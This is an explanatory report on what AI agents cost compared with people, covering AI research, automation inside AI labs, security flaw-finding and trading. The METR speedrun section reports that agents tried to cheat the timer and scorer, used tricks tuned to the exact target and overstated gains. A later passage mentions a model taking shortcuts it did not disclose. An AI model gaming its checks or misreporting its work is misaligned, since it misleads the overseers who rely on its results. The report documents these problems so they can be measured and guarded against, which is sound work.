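Estimates of an agent's hourly cost usually count only tokens, but AI research also needs experiments, which can cost more than the tokens or the researcher. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that includes all of this spending. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is better value below that budget and the person is better value above it. The measure works best on problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster, whereas the time horizon requires tasks that an agent either passes or fails.

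Suppose a person needs *h* dollars to achieve each 1% of improvement, and an agent achieves an improvement of *s*(*x*) per cent for *x* dollars. The expenditure horizon is the value of *x* at which *s*(*x*) = *x*/*h*. For example, let *h* be $2,500, and let the agent find a 1% improvement with its first $500 and nothing after that. A person would achieve only 0.2% for $500 but would match the agent's 1% at $2,500, so the expenditure horizon is $2,500.

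A sensible buyer would stop spending on the agent at $500, when it has run out of ideas, and pay a person for any further progress. This saves $2,000, because a person would have charged $2,500 for the same 1%. METR calls this the cost saving. It reflects the agent's economic value better than the horizon does, but it is harder to estimate.

The two curves cross only if an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's. METR explains this with an apple-picking model where agents can reach only some of the fruit. They pick it quickly and cheaply, then have little left to do, and a second agent would mostly reach for the same apples. If agents' returns stopped diminishing faster than people's, the horizon would disappear. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, many developers would count it as full automation.

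### A race to train a small model

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of the methods also work on much larger models. According to METR, developers of such models, including Kimi K2, adopted Muon, a training algorithm from the speedrun.

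To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two contestants who held 25 of the records. They estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record from the code. After correcting for the model's underestimates, METR got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

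METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days and had 32 GPUs for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster.

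At METR's rate, people would have charged about $3,750 for a 1.5% speedup, so spending $10,000 on a run is a poor buy, though spending the first $3,300 is not. But the estimate of human cost matters a great deal, and METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher figure.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
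| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR expects the speedup at the crossing point to be more stable than the horizon itself. This speedup is the horizon divided by the human cost. For Opus 4.8, it is 1.44% at the highest human cost, 1.32% at the middle one, and 0.12% at the lowest. So if people can find a 1% improvement for $1,000, agents are worth using only for the first trivial gains. The interviews leave out earlier research and general thinking time, which suggests the true human cost is higher than $2,500.

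Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which fits Catanzaro's remark that his team's computing cost more than its people. If experiments account for 80% of a $10,000 run, the run would still cost $8,000 even if tokens were free. METR thinks a more economical set-up would cut costs considerably without changing the horizon or the best result much. Among the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same speedup, so halving the price would add only one more such step. People also needed far fewer experiments. One contestant spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records and told METR that the constraint was a lack of ideas.

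METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the two best agents' work. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas, which accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. Most of the other ideas were "fiddling with knobs", such as changing the length of a training stage, and would be less useful for training other models. Counting only the ideas the maintainer would have accepted, the Opus run produced a speedup of about 0.9%, which people would have achieved for around $2,250.

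The agents also tried to cheat in early versions of the task, so METR moved the timer and the scoring program into files the agents could not edit, and added a check that the model was untrained when the timer started. In the final runs, agents still used tricks tailored to the exact target, such as stopping as soon as one noisy measurement reached it. The maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable but would have rejected them in this form. A test that takes two minutes to run can still be expensive to build, because someone has to find and close the loopholes.

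These results are already dated because, as The Decoder points out, METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which came out after the models in the study. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps for similar results, but by METR's reasoning, making an agent cheaper would help less than giving it better ideas. METR also measured agents working alone, whereas researchers normally work with them. A person helped by an agent could do better than either alone, although METR has found cases where people did worse with AI than without it.

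### How much of their own work AI companies have handed over

Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Its share passed 90% in September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The filing also put daily code contributed per engineer at over 45 times its 2024 level.

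Research has moved more slowly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the estimate, which is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI means a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

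These figures don't measure how much faster the companies are making progress. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

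Agents can greatly increase the amount of code written while speeding up progress only a little, if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and agents make it 45 times as fast. The total time then falls by only about 29%, because the other 70% takes as long as before. More code may also need more reviewing, which would reduce the gain further.

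A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if progress is getting harder and AI is offsetting the added difficulty. Neither measures how much slower the work would have gone without agents.

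### Human attention as the bottleneck

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's own staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary of the study, Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The researchers counted only sessions employees had started, included the time of any subordinate agents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week.

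These hours measure how long the agents ran, not how long the work would have taken a person. An agent that does a day's work in ten minutes adds only ten minutes to the total, while a failed overnight run adds the whole night. The six-to-one ratio therefore doesn't mean that agents do six times as much work as people, and it isn't enough to calculate an hourly cost.

Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the weekly reading time by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

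The study assumes that a token is three quarters of a word and that people read 250 words a minute, so a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour. At the public price of Claude Fable 5.2, an agent writes that many tokens for 80 cents. Paying an engineer $150 an hour to read the text therefore costs nearly 190 times as much as having the agent write it. The agent's bill also includes the tokens it reads, but even if the bill were ten times higher, the engineer's reading would cost far more. If employees had to read everything agents wrote, a cheaper model would hardly change the total cost of writing and checking.

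Staff read a fraction of what their agents produce and spend more time organising the rest. The share of sessions spent managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes employees acting as managers even when they supervise no people. Some staff had one agent review another's output or sort other agents' requests by urgency. One engineer complained that agents asked for help with trivial and serious problems in the same tone.

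Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply, which limits what a company gains from faster models. Anthropic's fast mode runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed and doubles the token price. If an agent works for 20 minutes of a 100-minute session, fast mode would at best cut that work to eight minutes, making the session 12% shorter. A company could gain more by making agents' work easier to check.

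Wilmers and colleagues also looked at quality. Park reports no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reversed agent-written and human-written code, comparing code that the same person submitted to the same part of the codebase in the same month. This is encouraging, but the measure covers only deletions within 90 days, so it misses flaws that nobody notices in that time.

Anthropic has not published the underlying data, and because the company tripled in size within a year, the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of growth. Anthropic also had an interest in the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. The finding about attention is easier to trust than the productivity claims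 because it is awkward for a company that sells agents.

### What an uncaught error costs

Some errors do far more damage than others within a single AI company. An error in a throwaway script may waste ten minutes of an engineer's time, while one in the code that trains a large model could waste the whole training run. METR notes that developers may not learn how well a training method works at full scale until they have spent millions of dollars on computing.

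Suppose using an agent instead of a person saves $2,000 on a change to the training code, but a flaw in that change would ruin a $5 million run. If checking costs the same for both and speed brings no gain, the agent saves money on average only if its rate of uncaught errors is less than 0.04 percentage points higher than the person's. Very few tests could measure a difference that small.

Some flaws could carry over from one AI model to the next. Agents can write training data and the tests developers use to decide whether a new model is safe. If a flawed test makes a model look safer than it is, the company may release that model and also use it to build the next one. Much of the harm could fall on customers and the public, and the company may not count that harm when deciding whether to automate the work.

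Automatic tests catch code that crashes or gives the wrong output, but they are much less useful for catching a mistaken research conclusion that seems plausible. Even in the speedrun, where a computer measures every result, METR had to repeat measurements more than 40 times to separate real gains from noise. Anyone who trusted GPT-5's own scores would have wrongly concluded that it had made progress.

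Experienced staff can catch errors that tests miss, if they have time to look. In an August 2025 survey by Anthropic (2025), a security engineer described a solution by Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way" and said that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. But the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026. Hochstein warns that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones, who are best able to notice this kind of mistake.

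People also miss errors. METR reports that a setting in the speedrun's code had silently stopped working, and contestants overlooked it for months until an AI system called Station found it. It is therefore reasonable to have agents check other agents, and at Anthropic's volume of output it may be unavoidable. But two copies of a model may miss the same errors, and an agent's account of its own work may be incomplete, as Google found when a model took shortcuts it did not mention.

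Software and research work inside AI companies is harder for outsiders to assess, because it happens on the company's own computers and often involves models that nobody else can use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how well companies oversee their agents, and commits Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Such access can be valuable. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one company's monitoring of its internal agents.

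### Why this work came early

High prices don't explain which work engineers gave to AI agents. The engineers and researchers whom Anthropic surveyed in 2025 gave Claude work that was easy to check, low in stakes or boring, and kept high-level design for themselves. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would otherwise not have been done at all, including small tools and minor repairs that were not worth a person's time. People use a tool this way when it is cheap. If agents had been too expensive for ordinary work, engineers would have saved them for their most valuable problems.

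The reading times allow a rough comparison within one company. Engineering and research staff had agents produce about 16 times as much text as legal and policy staff and ten times as much as finance staff. All of them could use Claude, a token costs the same in every department, and pay is unlikely to differ by nearly as much. Ease of testing cannot account for the whole gap, because coding produces a lot of text and developers built many of their agents for programming. But it explains the gap better than price or wages do, and it fits what the engineers said. One praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

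Testing also affects what models learn to do. When a program can score answers automatically, a developer can train a model on a vast number of practice attempts. This is much harder for strategy or research taste, where it may take months to learn whether a decision was good. One of the sharpest changes in Anthropic's hiring was for performance engineers, who make software run faster. Their work is specialized, but anyone can measure the results by timing the software.

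Strategic value probably explains how hard the companies have pushed automation. A faster way to build models is worth far more to an AI developer than the wages it saves, and OpenAI has set itself a deadline of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI described its progress the same weekend its chief scientist called for the industry to slow down. Strategic value does not explain which tasks were automated first, because agents started with debugging rather than the more valuable work of choosing research directions, and people still made most of the important choices in 2026.

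## Finding security flaws in software

Most hours spent looking for security flaws produce nothing, unlike ordinary debugging, where an hour usually produces something useful. Occasionally, though, the search turns up a mistake that would have let a stranger steal data or shut down a service. A buyer therefore cares more about an agent's cost per flaw found than its cost per hour.

### What a rare success costs and what it is worth

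If a $50 run finds a serious flaw one time in 400, the cost-of-pass is $20,000 per flaw. If every run has the same independent chance of success, 400 runs still have a 37% chance of finding nothing, and a buyer who wants to be 95% sure of finding at least one flaw must budget for about 1,200 runs, or $60,000. A large company can absorb the cost of repeated failures more easily than a freelance researcher can.

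Bug bounties, the rewards companies offer outsiders who report flaws, give a rough idea of what a flaw is worth to a defender. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). At that price, $50 agent runs pay for themselves if one in 3,440 earns the reward, while a $500 bounty would require one in ten. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026).

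A bounty only has to be large enough to attract reports, so it can be well below the harm a flaw might do. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) puts the average cost of a security breach at $4.44 million and estimates that 31% of breaches start with a software flaw. A $20,000 search is worthwhile if fixing the flaw it finds lowers the chance of one such breach by about half a percentage point. Many flaws would not reduce a single company's risk that much, since only about 1% of those published in 2025 were known to have been exploited anywhere by the end of the year. Finding a flaw in software that thousands of companies use is much more likely to be worth $20,000, but only if somebody counts the losses of all those companies.

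### Measured costs

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total. The one that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833. The cost per flaw can therefore be put at $50, $800 or $20,000, depending on whether one counts only the run that found the worst flaw, divides the total among all the findings, or attributes the total to the worst flaw alone.

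DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported an even lower cost from its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average of about $152 per task and compares it with bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from real open-source software. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted, and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software.

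That comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the $152 is the cost per successful submission, which could be as small as a correct verdict on somebody else's report, and several teams could score for the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, including fixes. Only $82,000 of this went on language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for models, so together the teams used less than 40% of the money available.

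Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ten professional testers and several AI agents access to a university network of about 8,000 machines. They scored each valid finding for difficulty and seriousness. They ran two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, with different models, and counted only its first ten hours of work to match the people's time.

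The cheaper version of the agent cost $18.21 an hour and the more expensive one $59. The average American penetration tester earns about $60 an hour, less than half of what METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, so high wages don't explain why this work is attractive to automate. The $59 version came second overall, with nine valid findings in ten hours, or about $66 per finding. The professionals averaged about seven, or $87 per finding at average pay. The $18 version produced six valid findings at $30 each, but they were less serious, and five of the professionals beat it.

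These prices leave out supervision. Because the network was in use, a member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. One full-time observer on a penetration tester's pay would raise the cost of the two versions to $78 and $119 an hour, more than a person costs. The observers in the study were computer science students, and they saw no agent stray outside the permitted systems. Lin and colleagues warn that the sample was small and that the IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

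Later studies report much lower costs on easier targets. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a search of eight open-source projects that cost $1,461 and found 144 flaws that a program could reproduce, or about $10 per flaw. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave each of four agents ten known flaws and the place in the program to start from. A success cost between $0.86 and $9.87, including failed runs. Both extremes came from the same model with different software around it, and the agent with the highest bill succeeded only half the time.

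| Test | What counts as a result | Computing cost per result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Any reported finding | At most $417–$833 |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | A distinct flaw, often with a fix | About $5,000 |
| ARTEMIS on a university network | A valid finding | $30–$66 |
| OpenAnt on eight projects | A flaw reproduced by a program | About $10 |
| Four agents on known flaws | A crash in a flawed program | $0.86–$9.87 |

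Differences between the targets probably explain much of this spread. OpenAnt's search of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, cost $3.58 per reproduced flaw. Its search of OpenSSL, an encryption library that experts have examined for decades, cost $443 and yielded one reproduced flaw. Heavily used software can be the most expensive to search because people have already found the easy flaws, but its remaining flaws can also do the most damage.

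### When computing costs as much as the researcher

The security company Tenable has published one of the most detailed accounts of what this work costs. *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that one of its engineers ran Mythos 71 times on 37 code repositories in June 2026, at a total cost of $41,718. The median run cost about $47, but the mean was $588 because a few deep searches of large services made up most of the total. The most expensive run cost just over $9,000.

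At that rate, the engineer would use nearly $500,000 of computing a year, according to Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*. That is four times the average pay of a penetration tester. Tenable says the model lets one senior researcher do the work of five. If so, the $500,000 replaces four other people at average pay, and the cost ratio is almost exactly one, at $60 per human-equivalent hour. Senior researchers earn more than the average, which would make the model cheaper by comparison, but the figure of five is an impression rather than a measurement. Even so, agents in this field can cost about as much as people, which was rarely true of the routine coding tasks in METR's records.

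Tenable keeps cheaper, rule-based scanners for everyday checks and recommends the model for occasional deep searches, because running it continuously would cost too much. This largely fits the selection argument.

Tenable also found that each repeated search of the same code finds about half as many new flaws as the one before, so the cost per new flaw doubles with every pass. If a service has 16 flaws and each pass costs $588, the first pass finds eight at about $74 each, the second finds four at $147 each, and the third finds two at $294 each. Tenable stops after three passes. More passes make sense when flaws are more valuable. If each flaw were worth $20,000 and checking were free, it would make sense to continue through the ninth pass, which would have only about a 1 in 32 chance of finding a new flaw, for an average cost of about $18,800 per flaw.

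### Access by trust as well as by price

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so being willing to pay was not enough to get it. They received it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could use similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company restricted access because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The programme had about 50 partners in May 2026, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that it later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Tenable says that partners may use the model for research but may not build it into products they sell.

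Its successor, Mythos 5, is available only to buyers Anthropic approves, which limits its use far more than the price does. It costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, a quarter more than Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale. According to Penligent, a security vendor, approved users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. A separate Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use other Claude models without some of the usual safeguards.

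The US government has also limited access to advanced models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

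Choosing users by trust gives access to different people than choosing them by price. A criminal group might pay $20,000 for a flaw, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used library might be unable to pay anything. Glasswing is meant to exclude criminals and help such volunteers, and Anthropic has itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Glasswing also favours established organisations, which are more likely to have staff who can check the results.

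Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. The first objection looks too strong, because Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The complaint about secrecy is fair, because access to the model is restricted and few people outside the programme can check its results.

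The restriction may also be short-lived. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed evidence from more than 50,000 sources and concluded that agents could find, confirm and fix real flaws without human help by October 2025, before Mythos existed. Within months, models that anyone can download could also find and confirm flaws on their own. Developers can't choose who uses a downloadable model, so the main limits are the cost of computing and the skill to use it.

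### False alarms and faulty fixes

Finding security flaws suits an unreliable agent because a false alarm usually wastes only a reviewer's time. Suppose a flaw is worth $20,000 and a reviewer paid $250 an hour spends an hour on each report. Leaving aside the cost of running the agent, the reviews cover their cost if one report in 80 is real. A missed flaw leaves the software no worse than before, unless its owner takes the clean result as proof of safety and stops looking.

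A program can check for some flaws, which makes false alarms even less of a problem. Carlini and colleagues focused on mistakes in how software handles memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm them, and had no false positives of this kind in FFmpeg, a video-processing program. DARPA's scoring also penalized errors lightly. A team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only 6% of its score on a challenge.

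An agent that changes a live system has much less room for error, because one failure can cost far more than the agent saves, as with changes to the code that trains a large model. Tenable advises companies not to let the model write fixes when they first adopt it, and warns that a fix rushed out without full testing can turn one flaw into two. People write faulty fixes too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

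Ordinary tests may not catch a bad fix. Haynes (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, reports how agents performed on coding tasks taken from past security fixes when they were not told that a flaw existed. Claude Fable 5.1's code worked 87.2% of the time but was secure only 37.4% of the time, so about half of its solutions would have passed a functional test despite being insecure. An agent asked to repair a specific flaw should do better, but a reviewer would still need to check whether the code is secure as well as whether it works.

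False alarms become a serious problem when one person collects the reward and another does the checking. Suppose somebody sends a company 100 AI-written reports that cost $1 each to produce, and one earns a $500 bounty. The sender makes $400. If staff who cost $100 an hour spend half an hour on each report, the company pays $5,000 in wages to confirm a flaw it valued at $500.

Bounty programmes have begun to change. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended theirs in January 2026 (*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, 2026). The software host GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). A private scheme lets a company choose whose reports it reads, so trust now affects who can sell flaws as well as who can use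 the best models to find them. Pesoli and colleagues expect companies to pay less for suspicions and more for reports that include proof, tests and a proposed fix.

### The queue of unfixed flaws

Finding a flaw is useful only if somebody fixes it, and fixes have not kept up with discoveries. By late May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms and Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and found that 90.6% were real. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports.

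The gap was still large about five months into the project. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public record and 202 were listed there as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, but maintainers considered only 51.3% that serious. Overrated flaws make the queue worse because maintainers may work on them before more dangerous ones.

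Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its checked findings are real, because the record has 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings, more than it has fixed ones. But those 247 are 9% of the entries, about what we would expect if Anthropic's claim were true. Most of the remaining entries are still waiting for a fix, so the withdrawn or duplicate share could rise.

Public records show a similar imbalance. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not change noticeably. They measured fixing times for about 1,400 flaws that had already reached a maintainer, so their data would not include any time findings spent waiting for a person to check them before that.

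Cheaper models would not shorten either queue. Pesoli and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier campaign in which Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox. Carlini and colleagues say every report described a real bug, but Mozilla accepted only 22 as security flaws. Pesoli and colleagues assume that computing cost $5,000 to $20,000 for the whole campaign and that experts spent half an hour to two hours checking each report. For each accepted flaw, that gives $227 to $909 for computing and $255 to $2,545 for checking. If the model were free, the total would fall by 47% at the low end of both ranges and by 26% at the high end. These totals exclude the cost of writing and testing fixes.

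Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it can fix flaws much faster than open-source projects can. Anthropic reported that, within three weeks of the launch of its scanning tool for businesses, customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who may have to do unpaid work checking and fixing the flaws that a well-funded company's agents find.

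## Trading in financial markets

A trade soon produces a gain or loss that anyone can count, whereas a software flaw can go unconfirmed for months. A single trading decision can also be worth more than one in almost any other kind of work. For example, a 1% move on a $10 million position is worth $100,000. If high prices lead firms to use agents for their most valuable work, trading desks should be among the first to use them.

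Computers did much of the trading in financial markets long before language models existed. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) cites an estimate that hedge funds that trade by algorithm did about 27% of all share trading in 2017. Their programs follow fixed rules or statistical models, and the fastest trading programs react in microseconds. A language-model agent reads prices and news, reasons about them in text, and proposes or places an order. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that agents in the start-up's Alpha Arena contest made a decision every two or three minutes. At that speed, they compete with analysts and portfolio managers rather than with the fastest trading programs.

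### The price of a decision

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) replayed 416 recorded trading situations with several models. Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61, or 49 cents per decision. Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus cost $8.25, or 2 cents per decision, and the quality of its choices was statistically indistinguishable. On a $10 million position, one basis point (a hundredth of one per cent) is $1,000, so even the more expensive decision costs about 0.0005 basis points. In the simulated market in Wang's *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), filling an order costs at least 5 basis points, or $5,000 on the same position, which would pay for about 10,000 decisions by Claude Fable 5.

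The price of inference still matters for small accounts. An agent that decides every three minutes around the clock makes 480 decisions a day. At 49 cents each, they cost $235 a day, which is 2.35% of a $10,000 account but less than a quarter of a basis point of a $10 million one. A high price therefore favours large accounts, whatever kind of trading they do.

Delay can cost far more than inference. Wang tested a simple rule on news from 2026: buy a share for one day after a headline reports unexpectedly good earnings or a better forecast, and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 32 basis points per trade in a careless simulation that matched headlines to prices by date, so the program could trade at a closing price set before the headline came out. When the program had to wait for the next market opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference is worth $38,700 on a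 $10 million position. A faster agent couldn't have captured all of it, because prices can jump before anybody has time to trade, but Wang found no measurable part of the move left to exploit an hour after publication.

As with other high-stakes work, the choice between an agent and a person for trading a large position depends almost entirely on which one trades better. If the agent's decisions are one basis point worse, the firm loses $1,000 on each $10 million trade, however cheap the agent is.

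### What agents do at banks and funds

Financial firms use language models widely but rarely let them trade alone. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes agents at UBS that send advisers thousands of alerts a day and can execute trades and transfers once an adviser approves them. Morgan Stanley says its agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. BNY gives its "digital employees" logins and a human manager who checks their work.

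Investment firms have automated more of the preparation. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a business owned by Apollo now assembles proposed portfolios of 200 to 400 loans in minutes instead of two or three days. The portfolios are 80% to 90% complete when managers receive them to finish. At Bridgewater, agents suggest research questions and investors decide which to pursue. Citadel Securities tested a system that flags internal projects likely to run into trouble. Of 100 flagged projects that had looked healthy, 18 deteriorated within three months, compared with 10 of 100 unflagged ones. An 82% false-alarm rate would cause ruinous losses in trading, but here a false alarm only leads someone to check a project again.

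In research, JPMorgan has tested eight agents that classify market conditions and shift money between investments accordingly. On about two decades of past data, all eight beat a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds after adjusting for risk, and the best added 0.7 percentage points a year. Such results are hard to interpret because the models may have learned what happened from their training data. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual shares had moved during 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer clearly different from zero.

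Optiver, a trading firm, gave language models the exam it sets its interns. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* reports that the models did about as well as the interns, whose median score was 61%. The models did worse than the firm's traders in a simulation meant for people with six months' experience. A model would often adjust its price correctly after one piece of news, make a trade, and then ignore the next piece. Optiver's test is undated, and newer models did better on it than older ones, so the gap may have narrowed.

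St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in saying so, but their employers' practice supports them. Agents have more freedom with small sums. Robinhood, a brokerage popular with amateur investors, lets customers trade through AI agents (harbourfrontquant, *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*). Giving agents more freedom with small sums is nearly the reverse of what the selection argument predicts, and closer to Kremer's model, in which less reliable workers handle less valuable work.

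### Contests with real money

In the first Alpha Arena contest, which began in October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days without human help. The models saw prices and technical indicators but no news. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a rise or fall in price with borrowed money. At the maximum leverage of 20 times, a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the trader's stake.

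Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, while the other four models lost heavily. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives a final balance for GPT-5 that implies a 59% loss. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) puts the loss at 63%. By either set of figures, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money. Qwen made only 43 trades, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 and paid fees on each. The contest had no control account that just held Bitcoin, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from market movements.

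The models were also easily confused by how data was presented. In early trials, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order despite notes explaining the order. But some could stick to a plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held one Bitcoin position through 443 consecutive reviews over nearly 16 hours, until the price reached its target and the system closed the trade.

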